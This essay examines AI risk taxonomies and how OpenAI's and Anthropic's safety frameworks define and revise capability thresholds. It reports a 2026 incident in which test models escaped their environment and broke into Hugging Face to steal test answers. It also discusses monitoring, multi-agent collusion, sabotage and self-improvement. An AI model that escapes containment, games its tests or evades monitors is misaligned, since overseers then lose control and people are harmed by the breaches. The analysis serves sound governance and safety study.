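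NIST's generative AI profile, a July 2024 supplement to its general guidance on AI risk, sorts risks mainly by the kind of damage. Six of its twelve categories concern what a model produces: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confidently stated falsehoods; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; harmful bias; and damage to the reliability of public information. Four cover privacy, computer security, intellectual property and the environment. The last two are "human-AI configuration" (how people relate to AI systems) and "value chain and component integration" (parts from outside suppliers).

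NIST wrote the profile with a public working group and published a draft for comment in April 2024. In the final version, it widened a category for dangerous or violent recommendations to include hateful content. Politics may affect later revisions, because the White House called on NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent guidance. NIST has covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, in separate documents. In August 2025, it proposed security controls for single agents and groups of agents without adding a thirteenth category to the profile.

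MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE and a group of companies including Microsoft began it in 2020, modelling it on an older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS is a table in which each column lists the known ways to achieve one of an attacker's goals, such as gaining access or stealing data. The entries come from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, many of which MITRE publishes as case studies. MITRE updates ATLAS often, and in October 2025 it worked with the security company Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking AI agents, including ways to plant false information in an agent's memory.

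The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, publishes a separate list of weaknesses for each kind of software. It released its first top ten for applications built on language models in 2023 and a revised edition in November 2024. Volunteers propose weaknesses, debate them and vote on which to include. In December 2025 OWASP published a top ten for agents, with entries for insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and "rogue agents". The fixed length of ten makes the lists easy to use, but a weakness that is as dangerous as before can drop off because others have become more pressing.

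The more recent *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, sorts risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It draws on safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments. According to the report, the first three areas have already produced considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The organisers plan to publish a new report each year.

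### Classifying one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models were looking for the test answers, which they took from Hugging Face's production database.

Someone recording this incident in the MIT repository would enter an AI system as the cause and "pre-deployment" as the time. Intent is harder to classify because the models broke in to reach a goal, which makes the break-in an expected result of their actions, but OpenAI had not expected it. The closest subcategory covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. It fits imperfectly, because OpenAI had set the goal and the models came up with an unauthorised way of reaching it.

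With OWASP's list for agents, the same person would look for a weakness in the system around the models. They could reasonably choose "Rogue agents", which covers agents that exceed their authorised role, but the entry for abuse of identity and privileges fits too. A reader of the MIT entry would probably look at how OpenAI trained the models, and a reader of the OWASP entry at what the test environment allowed the models to reach. OpenAI promised work on both, so a company that relied on one scheme could have missed one of the two repairs.

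The incident also shows why sorting by impact is difficult. The World Internet Conference defines catastrophic risks as widespread and hard to reverse, and lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems as one of the main ones. OpenAI temporarily lost control of its models, but the known damage resembled that of an ordinary data breach. Someone classifying by the size of the damage would put the incident under critical systems or crime, while someone more concerned about how it happened would put it under catastrophic risks, where it might serve as a warning.

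### The cost of changing categories

Adding a category can improve a taxonomy but damage the statistics built on it. In OWASP's 2023 list for language models, LLM06 stood for disclosure of sensitive information. In the revised edition, it stands for "excessive agency" (giving a system more power than it needs). A company that counted its LLM06 incidents across both editions would mix data leaks with cases of excessive agency. OWASP also merged "overreliance", a separate entry in 2023, into "misinformation", so a count of overreliance would fall to zero even if users trusted the software as much as before.

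Health statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because they periodically revise the international list of causes of death. Their solution is to classify one set of records under both versions and calculate a comparability ratio:

C = cases in the category under the new scheme ÷ cases in it under the old scheme.

When the United States changed versions in 1999, the ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.7. The new rules alone cut recorded deaths from these diseases by roughly 30 per cent, so a researcher who wanted to see the real trend had to multiply the older figures by 0.7.

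The ratio works for a category whose boundaries have moved, but not for a new one such as MIT's multi-agent risks, because the old count is zero and dividing by it is impossible. Someone has to reread the old cases and reclassify them, which requires the original descriptions. An organisation that kept only a code for each incident cannot do this. Without reclassification, a chart of multi-agent incidents would show a sudden rise in 2025 whether or not they had become more common.

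Revising categories breaks the continuity of statistics, so regulators and researchers have good reason not to do it every few months. This is a weaker reason for leaving out a harm altogether, because a break in the statistics is easier to repair than years in which nobody recorded the harm.

### A category for unknown dangers

Any taxonomy omits the harms its compilers haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was meant to allow for these through an open category called "unknown unknowns", listed alongside cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep assessing whether to add to it. Its Preparedness team had to watch for emerging dangers and argue for adding them, with evidence for and against, and it reported monthly to the company's leadership and board. In a statement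 published on a US senator's website, Madry, who led the team, also promised a continuous search for unknown risks.

The April 2025 version has no such category. OpenAI explained its decisions on persuasion and nuclear weapons but did not mention this removal in its change log. Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers of his newsletter, thezvi, at the time that the log was incomplete.

There is a reasonable case for removing the unknown unknowns category. In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the removal, saying that the category "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The other categories had thresholds from low to critical, and a high score would stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but nobody can write a threshold for a danger that nobody has identified. OpenAI's sample scorecard from 2023 gave examples of tests for each of the four named categories. For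 unknown unknowns, it gave only the rating "Low", both before and after safeguards. A reader could not tell whether the team had searched hard and found little or had not searched. An empty category may also falsely reassure people that someone is dealing with a problem.

The category also fit poorly with the new framework's structure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations, which an unidentified danger cannot have. OpenAI could still revise its list, since it promised to review the framework at least once a year and kept a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly.

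Mowshowitz objected that revising a framework once a danger becomes known is completely different from treating unknown dangers as a threat in advance. He thought that defending only against moves one can describe in detail was bound to fail against a sufficiently capable system, which may find a route its developers did not foresee. He had also rated an OpenAI model from late 2023 on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), giving it 2.2 in the unknown unknowns category, the highest of his five scores. A person can evidently form a view about how much a model might surprise its developers, but such a score rests on intuition, and OpenAI could hardly delay a product because of it.

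Much of the disagreement is about the rating, and a company can search for new dangers without one. The claim that OpenAI ignored unknown unknowns is also slightly too strong. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, its work on them included a contest in which ten entrants each won $25,000 in credits for identifying unusual but plausible risks. However, a contest like this collects ideas and does not show what a particular model will do.

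Open-ended testing can show more, and a developer could measure how often it turns up something new. Alan Turing and I.J. Good devised a rule for estimating the chance of meeting a new type of thing from the types already seen:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total cases.

Testers can partly measure an open category of harm without first naming the dangers in it. Suppose they test without an assigned target and record 400 failures, 20 of which are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate is that about one in 20 further failures will be of a type nobody has recorded. This assumes that later failures come from the same source as earlier ones, which may not hold for a much more capable model, and it doesn't estimate how bad a new type would be. Still, if the proportion rose from one model to the next, the developer would have evidence that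 its list of harms was becoming less complete.

OpenAI's research categories do not replace the open category, because each covers a danger that OpenAI has already identified. It is also unclear who is now responsible for looking for dangers it hasn't identified. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

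### How developers score on searching for new risks

OpenAI was not unusual in lacking a formal search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the relevant quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. One group of criteria covered open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a system for dangers without a fixed list of what to look for.

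Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks focused on predefined risks such as weapons and hacking, and set out no process for detecting others. The median score for risk identification overall, which also covers known risks and how they lead to harm, was 16 per cent. Some companies already make stronger commitments than is typical, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 47 per cent.

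The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A developer might run good open-ended tests and still score zero because its framework doesn't mention them, or score well for promising a search that it carries out badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits and that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria also come from a proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is one of the assessors, so the assessors are comparing companies with their own view of good practice. These limits don't account for a near-zero score, since anyone can check whether a document contains a commitment to search.

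Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI, but they argue that improvement is urgent. If an AI accident could be irreversible or worldwide, developers cannot rely on accidents to complete their lists of risks. The European code of practice similarly requires developers to look for risks beyond the ones it names.

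### What OpenAI's framework had foreseen

The Hugging Face incident is a test of these arguments because it happened while OpenAI's 2025 framework was in force. It was unusual because the harm occurred during a test and involved more than one model, including a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had already recognized escape by an unreleased model as a threat. The framework applied to significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced what AI systems could do. For models with a high level of cyber capability, it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It also listed bypassing a test environment as a danger and gave an attempt to escape one as an example of evidence that a model was misaligned.

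The framework had much less on harm caused by testing itself. OpenAI treated tests mainly as a way to discover dangers. It had good reason to want them to reveal a model's full ability, so it called for testing versions that almost never refused a request on safety grounds. OpenAI followed this approach in July, when it tested models with reduced refusals and deliberately left its usual deployment safeguards off to measure the models' hacking ability. This made the measurement more accurate, but it also removed protections while the models were trying hardest to break into systems. The framework listed limits on internet access among its possible safeguards, but its wording leaves unclear whether a test counts as the kind of internal deployment that requires them.

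OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, but its framework almost entirely omitted dangers from models acting together. The nearest entry was a reference to a model "colluding with oversight models", meaning the models that monitor it. This covers collusion between a model and its monitors, but not among the monitored models. The safeguards described a single misaligned model, and a company can show that one agent is adequately contained without showing the same for several that share what they learn.

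Others had seen this gap. thezvi pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI divided risks into malicious users and misaligned models, whereas Google also considered mistakes and dangers from multiple agents. MIT's team added its multi-agent subcategory the same spring, and OWASP listed insecure communication between agents seven months before the incident. OpenAI had not listed the danger but could have found it by reading other organisations' taxonomies, which takes less effort than open-ended testing.

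A longer list might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI had the relevant safeguard but misjudged where the danger would arise. A list sorted by setting, with an entry for testing, might have helped more than adding another dangerous ability to the existing list.

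OpenAI first responded in July by saying it needed stronger alignment, better protection during cyber tests and closer monitoring of internal testing. By August it was promising an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it later began rewriting that framework. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models use tools. The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

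It is unclear how far the incident caused these changes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown their urgency. OpenAI was also acting on early evidence of the cyber abilities of Astra, which had no part in the break-in. The August post describes stronger isolation and monitoring in detail but has no separate section on agents that cooperate with one another.

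### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some harms become visible only after people have used a product for a long time. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk about the first framework, Madry argued that some dangers would never occur to a team however hard it thought, and that OpenAI had to release models carefully and learn from how people used them. Emotional dependence on chatbots partly supports his argument. In an afternoon, a tester can find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but not whether someone who talks to it every night for six months will withdraw from friends or be unable to stop.

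The possibility of emotional dependence on chatbots had been known for decades. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his very simple conversational program. NIST's 2024 profile mentions "emotional entanglement" under human-AI configuration, and the MIT repository includes emotional dependence under overreliance. But nobody knew how common or serious the problem would be once hundreds of millions of people had a fluent chatbot on their phones.

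OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in March 2025 in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice, but participants chose how long to spend, so the results do not show whether heavy use increased loneliness and dependence or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

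In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or roughly a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It then added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The harm had appeared first in general taxonomies, then in evidence from users, and then in a developer's routine testing. The European Union's new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery also followed widespread misuse.

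Emotional dependence is still not a tracked category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and it probably could not meet the company's criteria, because it develops gradually and people can often recover from it. Handling it outside the framework may be sensible, since a company can test for a harm without threatening to halt development over it. But a developer that learns about harms from use learns about them after some users have been harmed. It therefore has to watch for slow harms after release, including those that the people affected may not recognise or may not want to report.

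## Capability thresholds and how their wording changes

A developer usually sets a capability threshold for each danger on its list, often in only a sentence or two. Changing a few words can determine whether a model needs expensive protection. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by July 2026 it had rewritten that threshold four times. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, one day after saying that its newest model had not.

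### The parts of a threshold

A threshold for misuse usually has four parts: an actor, an ability, a harm and a degree of help. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The actor is the person with the basic technical background, the ability is help with getting and using the weapons, the harm is catastrophic damage, and "significantly" sets the degree of help. OpenAI's threshold is shorter but has the same parts. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes it as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

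Changing any one part moves the threshold. A model that explains textbook procedures clearly may help a novice a great deal without helping a virologist, so replacing "novice" with "virologist" would exempt the model. The degree of help is the hardest part to define because words like "significantly" don't specify an amount. Two testers could agree that the model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 15% and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

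If the danger is that an AI system will act by itself rather than help someone, the threshold has to describe what the system can do alone, whose work it could replace, or what would happen as a result. Anthropic has tried all three approaches for AI research.

A compute threshold is simpler, because it is set by the amount of calculation used to train a model, say 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer can work out the figure before training starts, and nobody has to interpret "significantly". But compute is only a rough guide to ability, because better algorithms let later developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Anthropic has used compute to decide when to test a model, not how to protect it. In October 2024 it adopted a rule to run comprehensive tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. Effective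 compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

An outcome threshold refers to the harm itself, such as the 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. This type of threshold is closest to what people care about, but a company that waits to observe the harm will be too late to prevent it. Some outcomes appear before any harm, such as faster improvement in a company's models. Anthropic's threshold for AI research now depends partly on the pace of that improvement.

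### From self-replication to AI research

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest one covered autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running. A model with this ability would have needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic later called this threshold an "attempt to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats".

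In October 2024, Anthropic demoted replication to a "checkpoint" in version 2.0. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer trigger them automatically. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first described were not dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

The 2023 policy had also named particular test tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that it replaced some placeholder tasks with what it considered a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Under one reading of the policy, this change required a formal revision. Version 2.0 therefore dropped the prespecified tests and required the company to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Testers could then improve their methods without rewriting the policy, but outsiders had fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

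The same version added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such systems might improve AI faster than the company could evaluate the new risks, and that they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The change of focus from self-copying to AI research seems sound, because speeding up AI research makes every other danger on the list arrive sooner, while the danger of a model copying itself depends mainly on what the copies then do.

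In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The two levels are far apart, because a company could replace its newest recruits with software and still progress only slightly faster if senior researchers' judgement or a shortage of computers was holding it back. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its main concern at the lower level was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, while at the higher level the pace of research is itself a danger.

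By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out the lower level. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that month, grouped the dangers differently, and the current policy has no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Instead, its new sabotage category covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. This fits the danger better, because a system with access to the company's training code could do damage even if it couldn't do all of a junior researcher's job. But the policy now has no earlier threshold on the way to dramatic acceleration, and it concedes that adding one "may be sensible".

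### Two years of progress in one

In version 3.0, Anthropic described dramatic acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic adopted the first meaning in version 3.1.

Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. In a normal year, suppose that developers use three times as much compute as the year before and that algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. It does not mean an 18-fold one, because progress compounds. More generally,

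rate of progress relative to normal = log(this year's scale-up) ÷ log(normal scale-up),

and log 81 ÷ log 9 = 2.

Now suppose that AI tools let researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, while compute still only triples. Algorithms become nine times as efficient, so the scale-up is 9 × 3 = 27. Overall progress is then only 1.5 times as fast as normal, since log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5. To reach 81 with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the researchers' productivity might achieve even less than a 27-fold scale-up, because experiments take time and computing power however quickly people write the code. A company in this position would meet the threshold as worded in February if "doubling" meant productivity, but would not meet it as worded in April.

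The choice of measure makes a large difference to the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but the staff's estimates would have to be six times too high to change the answer under the productivity reading.

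Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications and said on its update page that they did not significantly change the substance. But in the policy's changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The company may well have meant the rate of progress all along. But for anyone who read the February wording as being about productivity, the clarification made the threshold much harder to reach.

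### The July revision

It was also unclear what the doubled rate should be compared with. Suppose the scale-up was ninefold last year and is ninefold again this year, but would have fallen to threefold without AI tools because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. A ninefold scale-up equals two successive threefold ones, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been this year, even though progress is no faster than last year.

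In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic specified that this case does not meet the threshold. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic argues that if other causes keep slowing research down about as much as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect steady progress instead of acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to tie to something measurable.

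There are now two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that satisfies several conditions. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, and not just extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

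The July wording compares progress with the fastest past rate, which can change the result. Suppose that a company's progress was ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, then 27-fold a year for a long period because of ideas that owed little to AI. If AI then helps it make 81-fold progress in a year, it has made two years of 2018–2024 progress in one and meets the February wording. But 81-fold is only a third faster than 27-fold on a logarithmic scale, so the company doesn't meet the July wording. That would take 27 × 27, or 729-fold, progress in a year. Anthropic is close to facing this question, because its progress sped up in 2025 and it was fairly confident that the cause was something other than AI. The more of that faster progress it counts as unaided, the harder the threshold is to meet.

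Anthropic has a reasonable case for excluding steady progress, since a company whose models improve at the usual pace has the usual amount of time to test them. The case is weaker if speed isn't the only concern, because a company whose AI systems do most of the research may understand its own models less well, even at a steady pace. Progress could also speed up suddenly, for instance if better chips removed whatever had been slowing the research.

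### November 2026

Anthropic reported the next change to investors in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage on business risks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that the company was also considering a change to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

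On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the previous version's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before, Anthropic had announced its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card, the report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic said it did not believe Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

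Both statements can be true, because acceleration shows up only across a series of models. Mythos 5.2 could be about as capable as the existing trend predicts while Anthropic expects the next few models to improve much faster. The policy allows for this by including what the company expects as well as what it observes.

There is also a good reason to act on forecasts: by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is finished, and the company may already be using them to build their successors. But the policy does not limit how far in the future an expected doubling can be. If the policy is read literally, a company that foresaw a doubling in 2035 would already have met the threshold, and a company that wanted to delay could say that it did not expect one yet. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or state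 how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

### What the determination requires

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company had already launched the security research by April.

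Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause catastrophic harm, not even groups backed by powerful states or the developer's own chief executive. But it does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. In February it had ended its general commitment to pause, so reaching the threshold does not by itself stop any training.

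It is less clear how the determination affects duties that depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Outside experts must review an Anthropic risk report if it covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only if it has developed or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

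These definitions don't fit well with a threshold that a company can meet through its pace of progress. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of expected progress, but no existing model has crossed it, the company could argue that the outside review is not yet compulsory. It would be harder to use the same argument against the promise to delay, because that promise covers models the company is about to develop. Anthropic may not intend to argue either point, and it had already invited METR to examine its research. Another revision could easily close the gap that the July revision left.

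No such revision had appeared by 12 November. Zinner found that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

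### The critics' response

Some critics thought the determination was late. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had used leading indicators to estimate that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. If the normal scale-up is ninefold a year, that pace would produce about 76-fold in a year, and the threshold required 81-fold. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and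 Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

METR had already made a related complaint about the February edition. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR's broader assessment, which covered the period up to October, made the threshold look closer still. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR's best guess as a doubling of the pace over a year, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with the policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

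Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the system card because METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times only days earlier. This only partly undermines what Anthropic said about Mythos 5.2, since METR's estimate included more advanced models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz also gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, made before the latest of those models were added. But he has a point about Anthropic's presentation. A company's overall pace can meet the threshold, so assessing one model is only part of determining whether it has been met. Someone who read the card on 9 November would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

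Zinner objects that outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That is a serious argument, since a faster race would worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions also mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence and on Anthropic's account of what it expects.

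### Chemical and biological weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added an upper threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covering AI that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy in February 2026. In May 2026, version 3.3 of the policy revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

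A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if it lets the team design, test, produce and spread a weapon that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse without such a specialist. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

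All four parts have changed since the March 2025 wording. The actor is now a well-funded team instead of a state programme, and the ability covers everything from designing the weapon to using it. The harm is now compared to a familiar event. Most importantly, the new wording replaces "substantially uplift" with the more definite question of whether the team still needs to hire the specialist.

A model can meet either wording without meeting the other. Suppose a model cuts the time of every stage of a state's weapons programme by a third but cannot replace any of its scientists. It might well count as a substantial uplift under the old wording, but it does not substitute for scarce expertise, as the new wording requires. Suppose another model gives a private group the design skills of a leading virologist but adds little to a state programme that already employs several. That model could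 meet the new wording but not the old one.

The lower threshold, for known weapons, still depends on the word "significantly". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded in September that the model had reached the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the upper one.

The new wording of the upper threshold is clearer but still hard to connect with what testers measure. In one exercise quoted by Mowshowitz, teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports, some of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly and often cited research that was only superficially relevant. A model can therefore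 save a lot of time and still lack a specialist's judgement. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold, but wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have shown that it had.

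## More dangerous than what: the choice of baseline

Thresholds for misuse depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A person without the system might have only a search engine, last year's AI models, or a rival's model that is almost as good. Testers call the situation they choose for comparison the baseline, and a claim about uplift has no definite meaning until they name it.

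Claims about added risk have the same problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. If a company reports that its model poses little marginal risk but doesn't name the baseline, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or about as dangerous as other dangerous models.

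### Four baselines

Suppose testers want to know how much a new model helps small groups of untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. With the model, 16 groups in 100 succeed. The testers could compare this rate with the rate for groups in any of four situations. The numbers are invented.

| Baseline | What the comparison groups have | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
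| Internet only | Search engines, videos and online papers, with nobody to ask | 2% | 8 times |
| No AI at all | The internet, plus teachers, hired help and ordinary software | 4% | 4 times |
| AI of a fixed past date | All of this, plus the best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 2 times |
| Whatever is available today | All of this, plus every AI model now available | 15% | 1.07 times |

Depending on the baseline, the company could truthfully announce that its model makes success eight times as likely or that it makes almost no difference. A criminal without AI can still pay a technician, so "no AI" is a different baseline from "internet only", though people often treat them as the same. Researchers can enforce an internet-only rule more easily, but it overstates the uplift for anyone with useful contacts.

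Some companies have written a date into their thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. For AI self-improvement, it uses 2024. A model reaches the first self-improvement threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a very able mid-career engineer would. OpenAI does not explain why the years differ. One effect is that any help researchers already got from the AI tools of 2024 does not count toward the self-improvement threshold.

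In a footnote, Anthropic gives a team with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. The company formerly used a different 2023 baseline for known weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes the older wording, which compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources" and assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise. The current threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline.

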